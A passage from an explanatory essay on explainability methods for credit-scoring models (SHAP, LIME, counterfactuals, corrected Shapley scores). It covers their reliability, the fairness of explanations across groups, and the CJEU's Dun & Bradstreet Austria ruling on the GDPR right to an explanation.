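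Some of their other percentages make the problem look more common than it is. If signs are ignored, 62 percent of the functions have at least one case in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. But each function has 16 cases, and the counts imply that this happens in at most 10 percent of all cases. An irrelevant feature ranks first, as in the woman's refusal, in 1.9 percent of functions and 0.16 percent of cases. Most of these functions also look nothing like a lending model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to functions with any number of variables from four up, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

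The revised version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives an example in which SHAP assigns zero to the only feature that matters. A college's model predicts that every honours student will do one extracurricular activity, whatever her household or subject. For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, SHAP gives −0.5 to science, 0.08 to the urban household and 0 to her honours status. If the predictions for arts students without honours are lowered from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, honours status ranks first. The model still treats her exactly as before, since only its output for people unlike her has changed, as in the proof of the impossibility theorem.

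### Corrected SHAP scores

One reply is that Shapley's rule is fine and SHAP applies it to the wrong quantity. *The Explanation Game* (2025) blames these failures solely on the coalition value, which in SHAP is an average prediction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already proposed alternatives. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a coalition value with only two possible results:

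$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the decision,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the woman with no credit products, a coalition guarantees a refusal only if it contains all three missing products. Each missing product therefore gets an attribution of 1/3, and her clean record correctly gets 0.

An applicant still can't read the corrected scores as a list of useful changes. For the applicant with a debt ratio of 41 percent, inquiries had a SHAP value of 0.0625, although changing them alone would alter nothing. Her corrected scores are 2/3 for job tenure and 1/6 each for inquiries and debt ratio. Inquiries count as relevant because having fewer would help if she also got her debt ratio below 40 percent. She can't tell from the scores that longer tenure would be enough by itself but fewer inquiries would not.

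These scores also take a lot of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no efficient method can be expected to work for all of them. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases. A set of features passes if no case in the sample contradicts it, so the scores again depend on the choice of data.

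Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top features and equals 1 for a perfect match. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, between 0.31 and 0.37 on the Adult income data, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for several of the larger datasets. A low overlap mostly confirms that the two scores measure different things, and it doesn't show how many people SHAP would mislead.

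### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 5,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this in 2017, and Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe it as the standard approach in machine learning to helping people understand such decisions and change future ones. Software usually searches for the smallest sufficient change:

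$$x_c=\arg\min_{x'}\ \operatorname{dist}(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat d(x')\neq \hat d(x),$$

where $\hat d$ is the model's decision. Since the software runs the model on $x'$, the statement is true of the model. No background data or average applicant comes into it, and it includes the threshold, which attributions leave out.

The difficulty is that many such statements are true at once. The applicant with a score of 31 needs nine more points, and she could get them in any of these ways:

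| Change | Income | Debt ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less debt | 32,000 | 36 percent | 40 |
| More income | 50,000 | 45 percent | 40 |
| Some of both | 40,000 | 40 percent | 40 |

The smallest change depends on how the software measures distance. If the standard deviations are 20,000 for income and 12 percentage points for the debt ratio, "less debt" is smallest when the changes are added up, at 0.75 standard deviations against 0.82 for "some of both". "Some of both" is smallest by straight-line distance, at 0.58. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give her different advice without either saying anything false.

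For the woman with no credit products, any one of three equally small changes would get her approved. A program that reports the first one it finds might suggest a credit card on one run and a car loan on the next. If she got both, the lender would refuse her again for having two products. Giving her several counterfactuals is more honest than giving her one, but she would also need to know that they are alternatives.

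A counterfactual can also describe the model correctly but assume a change that is unrealistic for the applicant. The second row of the table holds the debt ratio at 45 percent while income rises by 18,000. But the applicant's debt payments are 14,400 a year, and if they stay the same, any raise also lowers her debt ratio. An income of about 37,300 would lower the ratio to 38.6 percent and bring her score up to 40. She therefore needs a raise of about 5,300, less than a third of the raise in the table.

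Advice based on an attribution can also become outdated when the lender retrains its model. Suppose a lender uses the model that looks only at the debt ratio and tells an applicant to lower hers by four points. If, before she reapplies, the lender switches to the equally accurate model that looks only at income, lower debts will not improve her chances.

An attribution method cannot always give applicants advice that is both stable and useful. Suppose a lender grants small loans of up to 5,000 and secured loans of 15,000 or more, and refuses everything in between. An applicant who asks for 9,000 is closer to approval if he lowers the amount, while one who asks for 11,000 is closer if she raises it. If a single number gives the direction of the best change, it is negative for him and positive for her. Somewhere between 9,000 and 11,000, the number must either jump from negative to positive,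 so that nearly identical applicants get opposite advice, or pass through zero, so that an applicant with two ways to get a loan gets no advice.

Neither attributions nor counterfactuals show whether a feature is related to repayment. Suppose only regular pay predicts repayment, but the lender records total income and one-off bonuses. An accurate model adds points for total income and subtracts points for bonuses to recover regular pay. An applicant with an unusually large bonus will see a negative attribution for it, although people with large bonuses repay as reliably as anyone else. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and reports that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all give them importance.

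### Showing that a decision was wrong

Advice on how to do better next time assumes that the refusal was correct. An applicant who thinks the lender misjudged her application needs grounds to contest the decision. Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help with this too.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods give very weak grounds for contesting a decision. They consider counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (which looks for a few feature values that are enough to keep the decision the same), and combine each with common-sense expectations about lending. Even if those expectations are right, a conflict with the explanation proves only that the model makes a mistake on some case similar to the applicant's, which may not be the applicant's own.

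Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to the applicant. If both people deserve the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake could be the other person's approval. Or suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. If LIME's linear model fits well enough, the lender's model must be inaccurate for some similar applicants, but its prediction for her could still be correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender has little reason to reverse a decision on this basis. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a counterfactual version of SHAP to do even worse, because it relies on predictions for people very different from her.

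They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- Conflicting models. If 30 percent of equally well-supported models would approve her and 70 percent would refuse her, at least 30 percent of them are wrong, whatever the right decision is. A lender that picked one of them arbitrarily took at least that risk of error.
- Incorrect data. If she can prove that her true details differ from the recorded ones, and the model would approve her with the true ones, the refusal has lost its basis.
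- Evidence the model ignored, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The second seems the strongest. The first shows that the decision was uncertain but not which way it should have gone, and a lender could reply that most of the models still refuse her. The third depends on someone at the lender being willing to judge what the contract is worth. All three require more from the lender than an explanation, but according to Freiesleben and colleagues, European data protection law arguably already gives people a right to all three.

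Attributions have a modest use in finding incorrect data. Suppose the applicant's true debt ratio is 35 percent, but the lender recorded 45 because it counted a loan she had repaid. An attribution of −15 for debt gives her a reason to check that figure. The "less debt" counterfactual would do the same, but the "more income" one would only suggest that she earn more. Huang and Grote also consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data. They suggest letting people choose a limited number of changes to test on the model. The applicant could then enter 35 percent and see that she would have got the loan, provided the lender had also shown her the value it used.

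### What happens when people use attributions

It is unclear whether people do better with explanations in practice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that researchers mostly evaluate attributions with computational tests, and that the less common user studies give mixed evidence.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports on 3,735 interactions in which people worked with a model's predictions and Shapley-based explanations of them. The setting was high-stakes decisions from tabular data, where analysts review predictions under time pressure. The version of the Shapley value used affected how clear the explanations seemed and how confident the analysts felt. In some cases, explanations raised confidence without making the decisions more accurate.

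These were professional reviewers, so the result is weak evidence about whether refused applicants would choose steps that work. But it is relevant to their chances of contesting a refusal. The person who reviews a complaint may see the same attributions, and a reviewer who has become more confident without becoming more accurate will probably be harder to persuade.

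## Whether people from different groups are given the same reasons

A lender can refuse equal shares of women and men and still judge them by different criteria. Take the earlier model with job tenure, credit inquiries and debt ratio, and replace the debt ratio with sex. A woman's predicted risk now depends only on her job tenure, and a man's only on his credit inquiries. If half of each sex have short tenure and half have many inquiries, the lender refuses half of the women and half of the men. For a woman and a man who both have short tenure and many inquiries, the SHAP values are:

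| | Job tenure | Credit inquiries | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Man | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0 |

The attribution for sex is zero, although sex determines which criterion applies. Someone who checked only the approval rates and this attribution would find nothing wrong.

This model violates the principle that like cases should be treated alike. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) traces the principle to Aristotle and notes that it does not specify who should be treated equally or why. Requiring equal approval rates is different because it compares groups, not individuals. A lender that applies one formula to everyone may approve a smaller share of applicants from a poorer group, though using a different formula for each group could make the shares equal.

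### Which differences count

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, state the principle as a condition on explanations:

$$P\bigl(E(X)\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=a\bigr)=P\bigl(E(X)\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=b\bigr).$$

Here $E(X)$ is the explanation, $X_{\text{rel}}$ is the set of relevant features, and $A$ is the person's group. Among people with the same relevant features, explanations must have the same distribution in every group.

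To apply this condition, someone has to say which features are relevant. When the third feature was the debt ratio, the condition allowed the two applicants different reasons, because they differed in that ratio and it is relevant to repayment. In the table above, the third feature is sex, which is not relevant, so the condition forbids different reasons. The attributions are exactly the same in both cases, so they can't show on their own which case a lender is in.

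People also disagree about what makes a feature relevant. Lenders would usually include anything that helps predict repayment. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* takes a view from liberal egalitarian philosophy that only features plausibly under a person's control can justify treating her worse. Income lost through illness is relevant on the lenders' view but not on this one.

### Comparing matched applicants

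Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, tested whether models that satisfy outcome-fairness criteria also weigh the same factors for comparable people. Their measure, counterfactual explanation consistency, works like this:

1. For each applicant, find the most similar person in the other group who had the same actual outcome, such as repaying. Similarity covers only "financial" features, which must reflect creditworthiness, be legal to use and not be strong proxies for group membership.
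2. Compute both people's attributions with Integrated Gradients, starting from the same reference case, which is the average person with the applicant's group and outcome.
3. Scale each list of attributions to length 1, measure the distance between them, and halve it.

If $g$ and $\tilde g$ are the two lists, the score is

$$\Delta=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}-\frac{\tilde g}{\lVert\tilde g\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

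The measure is 0 if the attributions have the same proportions and 1 if they are exactly opposed. The shared reference case matters because separate reference cases can create false differences. In the paper's example, one applicant earns 60,000 in a group that averages 50,000, and the other earns 62,000 in a group that averages 55,000. They are 10,000 and 7,000 above their groups' averages, so the higher earner gets a smaller attribution for income.

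The experiment used German Credit, the Adult income data, 2024 US mortgage records (HMDA) and 10,000 artificial cases. It compared women with men in German Credit and Adult, and white with non-white applicants in HMDA. Popoola and Sheppard tested an ordinary neural network, five models adjusted to equalise outcomes, and a network trained with a penalty for inconsistent attributions. They call it "hidden bias" when two matched people get the same prediction for different reasons. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the good outcome above a randomly chosen person without it.

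| Dataset | Score, ordinary | Score, outcome-adjusted | Score, trained for consistency | "Hidden bias", ordinary → consistent | AUC, ordinary → consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.56 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.21 | 68% → 17% | 0.735 → 0.693 |
| Adult | 0.48 | 0.48–0.60 | 0.08 | 68% → 1% | 0.907 → 0.876 |
| HMDA | 0.36 | 0.36–0.40 | 0.16 | 51% → 1% | 0.998 → 0.995 |
| Artificial | 0.29 | 0.29–0.62 | 0.28 | 39% → 30% | 0.992 → 0.996 |

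(For HMDA, the paper's text gives 0.26 instead of 0.16 for the network trained for consistency.)

Adjusting a model to equalise outcomes didn't make its attributions more consistent, and sometimes made them less so. German Credit is a weak example because all five adjusted models still had a gap of at least 0.13 between women's and men's error rates. The mortgage data is a better example because the ordinary network had a gap of only 0.006 but still scored 0.36.

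On these figures, accuracy fell modestly, by about four points of AUC on German Credit and three on Adult. Popoola and Sheppard also found that training for consistency alone reduced the gap in error rates on German Credit to zero, and they suggest that fair outcomes may follow naturally from consistent reasoning. A likelier explanation is that this model approved everyone, which would treat women and men alike but wouldn't separate good risks from bad. Seventy percent of the people in German Credit are good risks, so approving all of them gives an F1 score (a common accuracy measure) of 0.8235, exactly the figure reported for this model.

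### How much of the difference comes from the matching

A model can have a high score without using different criteria for different groups. Suppose the reference case in the lender's linear model earns 40,000 and spends 30 percent of it on debt. A woman earns 42,000 and spends 30 percent, so her attributions are +1 for income and 0 for debt. Her match, a man, earns 40,000 and spends 29 percent, so his attributions are 0 for income and +1 for debt. Their score is 0.71 even though the model ignores sex and the two are almost identical, because scaling both lists of attributions to length 1 magnifies tiny differences.

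Results on the artificial data suggest that this matters in practice. The outcomes depended only on ten financial features, which were independent of group, and the ordinary network predicted them almost perfectly. Treating the groups differently would hardly have improved its predictions, yet 39 percent of its cases counted as hidden bias. Most of that probably comes from imperfect matches. Popoola and Sheppard accept that such differences occur even in a model that treats groups identically, but they give no cutoff for when reasoning counts as different.

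The choice of matching features adds to the problem. For German Credit, the study matches people on the loan's amount and duration, the instalment rate, time at the present residence, age, existing credits and dependents. It doesn't match them on savings or the state of the checking account, so the method can pair a woman who has savings with a man who has none, and then count the difference in their attributions as bias. The study also lacks a simple control, which would be to match each woman with the most similar other woman. If those pairs scored just as high, sex would not be the cause.

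Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, reduce the problem by comparing two whole sets of attributions. They pick 100 matched pairs and test whether the SHAP values from one group could plausibly come from the same distribution as those from the other. Random mismatches can then partly cancel out, which they can't do when distances between pairs are added up. They call a model unfair if the test's p-value is 0.05 or lower.

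Wang and colleagues checked the test on models built to be fair, which used only features weakly correlated with group, and on models built to be unfair. Across nine datasets, the unfair models scored close to 0 and the fair ones above 0.9, except on German Credit, where the fair model scored 0.525. The test portion of that dataset has only 200 people, so the matches were poor. Searching all 1,000 people for matches raised the score to 0.708. They recommend choosing matches from at least 1,000 cases, which makes German Credit a doubtful dataset for measuring consistency between groups by any method.

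An ordinary model of the COMPAS data, trained with race among its inputs, showed the opposite mismatch, with fair reasoning but unequal outcomes. It passed the attribution test at 0.619, but the share of people it predicted would reoffend differed by 24 percentage points between African-American defendants and others.

Training for consistency can also penalise legitimate criteria. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) explains each person's prediction against several reference cases, one for each group, and penalises a model if the attributions vary between them. In a linear model, a feature's attribution varies by its weight times the gap between the group averages. Without rescaling, the penalty would therefore push the model to rely less on any feature on which the groups differ, including relevant ones such as income.

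### Guessing someone's group from the attributions

Another test doesn't need matched pairs. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, define equal treatment as attributions that are statistically independent of group. To test this, they train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from their SHAP values, leaving out the value for the protected feature, and then test it on new cases. If the attributions contain no information about group, the inspector can do no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5).

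Requiring SHAP values to be independent of group is stricter than requiring equal outcomes. A person's SHAP values determine her score, so if they are independent of group, the scores must be too. But scores can be independent of group when SHAP values aren't. Suppose women earn 30,000 on average and spend 25 percent of it on debt, while men earn 50,000 and spend 35 percent. The lender's linear model gives both groups an average score of 50. But measured against the overall averages of 40,000 and 30 percent, the average woman gets −5 for income and +5 for debt, and the average man gets the reverse.

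An inspector could often guess the sex of these applicants correctly, even though the lender uses one formula for everybody. Guessing better than chance therefore shows that the groups differ in something the model uses, or that the model uses it differently for them, but not which. Ferrara, who worked on the original study, writes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) that such guesses prove that a model treats groups differently, but they don't prove that it judges like cases by different criteria. Ferrara criticises tests of equal outcomes for flagging disparities that come from legitimate features, and the same objection applies to the inspector.

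The test does ignore differences that a model doesn't use. In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues included a feature that was correlated with group but irrelevant to the outcome. An inspector trained on the raw features flagged unfairness, while one trained on the attributions stayed near chance. They also compared every pair of racial groups in US census data about income and found that attributions revealed more about group than predictions did. Education was a major source of the difference. Whether this is unfair depends on whether education is a relevant criterion for the decision.

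Failing to guess people's sex from their attributions isn't conclusive either. In the model that scores women by tenure and men by inquiries, an attribution of 0.1875 or −0.1875 for tenure always belongs to a woman, and one of 0.0625 or −0.0625 to a man. A decision tree could learn this and be right every time. But Mougan and colleagues mostly used logistic regression as the inspector. It would do no better than chance here, because the attributions are spread evenly around zero for both sexes, so a lender that relied on it would pass a model with different criteria for women and men.

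### Explanations that fit some groups worse

People can also receive worse explanations because the explanation method describes the model less accurately for their group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity, which is how closely an explanation's own predictions match the model's. These are the results for LIME, in percentage points by which the worst-served group fell below the average:

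| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Intensive care | Death | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Recidivism | Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gaps in fidelity between groups were small for most of these models and very large for one. The group with the lowest fidelity wasn't always the minority. For the neural network on the Adult dataset, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average. That group must make up about two thirds of the data, so it was the men.

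SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used every feature, since its values always add up to the model's score. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanation to fewer features, as a lender does when it gives an applicant only a few reasons. Retraining LIME's linear models to focus on their errors narrowed the gaps on three datasets but not on the recidivism data. Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated law school admissions and estimated that unequal explanations could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. The estimate is only a rough illustration because it relied on figures for how people respond to explanations in a different task.

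Later work disagrees about the cause. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) varied simulated data and found that gaps between groups grew when the training data covered only part of a disadvantaged group's range, when a feature predicted the outcome differently in each group, and when the model lacked an important variable. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. Experiments on the Adult dataset supported the findings about differing relationships and missing variables.

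In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) mainly blame the explanation methods. They tested six methods on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. All six could show significant gender gaps in faithfulness, stability and complexity, even when the model had been trained only on balanced data. However, in some tasks the model had to identify the gender in the sentence, which is very unlike assessing a loan. The simulations seem a better guide for lending data, and their results suggest that the first thing to check is whether the model itself has poor information about one group.

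### Discrimination through other features

Many lenders leave sex and ethnicity out of their models. Standard SHAP then gives these features zero for everyone, but the model can still discriminate through correlated inputs. Suppose a lender deducts 10 points from anyone who lives in a certain district, where 80 percent of minority applicants and 20 percent of other applicants live. Minority applicants lose 8 points on average and the others lose 2. Two applicants from that district with the same finances get identical attributions whatever their ethnicity, so an audit that matched people on both finances and district would find perfect consistency. An audit that matched them on finances alone would often pair people from different districts and reveal the deduction.

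Conditional SHAP values can reveal some of this indirect reliance. But Mougan and colleagues constructed a case in which the protected feature's conditional SHAP value is zero for everyone, even though the model's output still depends statistically on that feature.

A developer could also hide the problem deliberately. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Dimanov and others, who altered a model to shrink the attribution of a sensitive feature and found that the model was still unfair.

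## The Dun and Bradstreet judgment and the right to an explanation in Europe

Whether an unstable or incomplete explanation breaks the law depends on what the law requires a company to explain. In the leading European case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit standing as too low. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had produced the assessment. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (C-203/22) that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result.

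The right comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers had argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which has less legal force than its articles.

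### What the agency told her

CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B appealed, arguing that it did not have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret, and lost in 2019. By then it had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, decided that this information was enough, although D&B had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked the CJEU for guidance.

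Equal weights reveal very little about a particular score. Suppose a score uses four characteristics and adds or subtracts one point for each standard deviation above or below the average. Someone who is average on three of them and three standard deviations below average on the fourth has contributions of 0, 0, 0 and −3. The weights are equal, but she couldn't learn from that which characteristic lost her the contract. Even a basic attribution would have been more informative than D&B's statement.

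The information D&B gave CK also seemed to be false. It said her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose at least the personal data it had processed (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought D&B should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the result.

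This would be an excellent explanation for an additive scorecard. Suppose an agency gives 10 points for a debt ratio below 30 percent, 5 points for 30 to 40 percent and none above that. Someone at 45 percent who is five points short of the threshold can see at once that 40 percent would have been enough. But in a model with interactions, a factor has no fixed number of points, and the formula may contain hundreds of trees.

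### What the court required

The CJEU held that a company must explain, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, "the procedure and principles actually ..." to a person's data to reach the result. It did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the court's standard. The person has to be able to understand which of her data the system used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also understand how the system used them. The duty applies even if the system is complicated.

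The court reached this reading partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English text has "meaningful" information, while the Dutch and Portuguese texts have words for "useful", the Romanian text has "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish texts stress importance. The court treated these meanings as complementary. A list of numbers that a person can read but can't use would therefore seem not to count as meaningful information.

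The Court of Justice also said that the Vienna court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the outcome. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't use the term. For example, the linear lender's refused applicant, who scored 31, could be told that she would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 36 percent instead of 45. The Court of Justice offered this only as one possibility, so it neither required counterfactuals nor ruled out attributions.

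A counterfactual can be valuable even when it offers no realistic way to get a better decision. If CK learned that she would have got the phone contract at a different address, she would be unlikely to move house to get it, but she would have a good reason to object to the decision.

### The right to contest a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if a contract makes them necessary, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human at the company intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Together, these rights are what contestability means in European data protection law. (If a law authorises the decision, that law has to provide its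 own safeguards.)

The CJEU said the main purpose of the information people receive is to enable them to express their view and contest the decision. People who don't understand why a system decided against them can't fully exercise those rights.

A person who contests a decision has to find something wrong with it, unlike someone who only seeks recourse. The company may have used false data, data it had no right to use, or an indefensible criterion. The judgment treats false data separately. Another part of Article 15 already lets people see the data a company holds about them and check its accuracy. To find a mistake that matters, an applicant needs both the recorded values and some idea of which ones affected the result.

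### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when that access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

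This procedure may matter more than the explanation itself for checking whether the explanation is true. CK can't tell whether D&B's account of her score is true, and the judgment doesn't clearly entitle her to the information she would need to find out. An authority with the formula and some other people's scores could recalculate those scores. But the court gave little guidance on how to weigh the competing interests, and an authority would need staff who can examine a scoring model. CK would also have to trust a check that she might never see.

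### What an attribution can supply

SHAP and LIME can meet some of the court's requirements.

| Requirement | What an attribution offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The person understands which data the system used | A number for each input | An input can get zero although the model uses it |
| The explanation covers the procedure and principles actually applied | The size and direction of each contribution to this score | The threshold, the interactions and, unless the company adds it, the comparison group |
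| The form is concise and intelligible | A short ranked list | What the numbers mean |
| The person can contest the decision | A hint about which data to check | Whether correcting the data would change the decision |

For a linear model, adding the threshold and the averages would fill most of these gaps. For the model with job tenure, credit inquiries and debt ratio, they wouldn't be enough, because the applicant with a debt ratio of 41 percent still wouldn't learn that the lender ignores inquiries when the ratio is above 40 percent. That rule is surely one of the principles the lender applied.

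Telling her plainly that her high debt ratio made her time in the job decisive would meet the court's standard better than the list does, because it would also give her a criterion to dispute.

### Which inconsistencies would defeat it

Some disagreements between explanations would not breach the judgment. The applicants at 41 and 39 percent get different main reasons because the model applied different criteria to them. Reporting those different reasons complies with the judgment, whereas giving both applicants the same reasons would misdescribe the procedure.

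Disagreement between repeated runs is much harder to defend. Two SHAP runs for one applicant in the German Credit data shared none of their top three features. The samples SHAP drew played no part in the decision, so a lender has no basis for presenting either list as the reasons it applied. Fixing the random seed would hide the disagreement, but the list would still depend on which samples SHAP drew.

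People can ask for an explanation long after a decision, and by then the lender may have retrained its model. If it runs SHAP on the new model, it may give reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. The lender therefore has to keep the old model, or compute and store the explanation when it makes the decision. An attribution averaged over many models also fails to explain the decision, unless the lender based the decision on their average.

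Different methods can both be right, as with the −4 and −6 for the same income, so their disagreement doesn't by itself make either explanation unlawful. But the lender must say what it is comparing the applicant with. Some versions are more clearly ruled out, such as conditional SHAP, which can attribute part of the result to an overdraft that the model never used. This would mislead an applicant who took the explanation as a list of the data used.

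Article 15(1)(h) doesn't require a lender to give women and men the same reasons, but the right of access is also meant to let people check whether a company processes their data lawfully. Article 22(4) largely bars automated decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. An attribution of zero for such a feature wouldn't prove that a lender complies, because the feature may still determine which criteria the model applies.

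The inconsistency in CK's case was cruder, since the explanation contradicted the decision. SHAP values for the actual score would have made such a contradiction harder because, unlike LIME's coefficients, they have to add up to that score. According to the CJEU, if the Vienna court confirms that the two results differed, D&B has to explain the difference, including how it arrived at the result used in the decision.

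### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

A company that has to explain a refusal may prefer an explanation that nobody can use against it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its case against SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals on this conflict. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging a model, from adversarial ones, where the two sides' interests conflict. A developer who gets a poor explanation of her own model will look for a better one, but a bank that has refused a loan has no such incentive. The bank usually deals with the applicant only once, so it loses little if she distrusts it.

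The argument goes as follows:

1. An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true.
2. For a complex model, there is no single true reason for a decision. There are many defensible explanations, which differ.
3. The company chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.
4. It can therefore pick an explanation that suits it, and an outsider can't show that another was more correct.

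The applicant refused by the linear lender shows how much this freedom can matter. Compared with all applicants, her attributions are −4 for income and −15 for debt ratio. Suppose that people who applied for the same type of loan earn 50,000 on average and spend 42 percent of their income on debt. Compared with them, her attributions are −9 for income and −3 for debt ratio. Both lists are correct, and either comparison is reasonable. But if the lender had counted a loan she had already repaid, the first list would be much more likely to help her find the mistake.

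Explanations can also be shaped deliberately to mislead, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

Bordt and colleagues give examples of how wide the choice is. With a common type of model, each person in the German Credit data had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression, even though the two models made the same decision about the person. On a breast cancer dataset, many changes to a single feature would have reversed a linear model's prediction, but no such change existed for a random forest with a similarly low error rate.

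Their most striking example compares a classifier that was 96 percent accurate on the cancer data with the same type of classifier trained on random labels. The two sets of SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, which suggests that people can't recognise a worthless model from its explanations alone. However, the evidence consists of plots for a few patients, so it doesn't show how often an expert would be fooled.

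The second step seems too strong as a general claim, because a precise question rules out many of the competing explanations. The argument is strongest when the law leaves the question open, and the CJEU left it fairly open. A lender that may choose between an attribution and a counterfactual, and then among a hundred counterfactuals, has a lot of freedom to protect itself.

### Ways to narrow the choice

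One reply is that a regulator could prescribe the method, its settings and the background data before anyone applies for a loan, so that the lender could no longer pick a convenient comparison group for each refusal. Bordt and colleagues accept that good default settings exist in some cases, but point out that the lender would still choose the model. Among equally accurate models, it could pick the one whose explanations are easiest to defend.

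Another option is for the company to disclose its code and training data to an outside examiner, who could verify that it had run the explanation software properly, retrain the model and produce alternative explanations. This would take considerable staff and money, and it wouldn't show which of several reasonable explanations the company should have given.

Bordt and colleagues favour testing the model directly. An examiner who can feed it cases of her own choice can measure, for example, whether it treats women and men differently. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are useless once an examiner has this access. Their argument is convincing for discrimination, because a company is unlikely to reveal it in its own explanations and it is easier to detect across thousands of cases than in one.

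It is less convincing for an individual refusal. CK had no access to D&B's model, and the authority became involved only because she complained. Without some explanation, many people would not know they had anything to complain about. An examiner can also check a counterfactual easily, because running the model once shows whether the stated change would have reversed the decision. If applicants could choose which changes to test, as Huang and Grote suggest, the company would lose most of its power to select them.

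Bordt and colleagues cite a 2017 argument by the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which companies appear to comply while the people affected gain nothing. Freiesleben, Meding and König are more hopeful about the law. They think it arguably already entitles people to stronger evidence than the popular explanation methods provide. Bordt and colleagues add that if lawmakers want a strong right to an explanation, companies would have to use simple models that people can interpret directly. An additive model would remove much of the ambiguity in feature attributions, but someone would still have to choose the comparison group.

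### Where the law stands

The CJEU interprets EU law but doesn't decide the dispute. The Vienna court has to determine what D&B must tell CK, and courts in other member states have to follow the CJEU's interpretation in similar cases. National courts therefore decide how much detail is enough.

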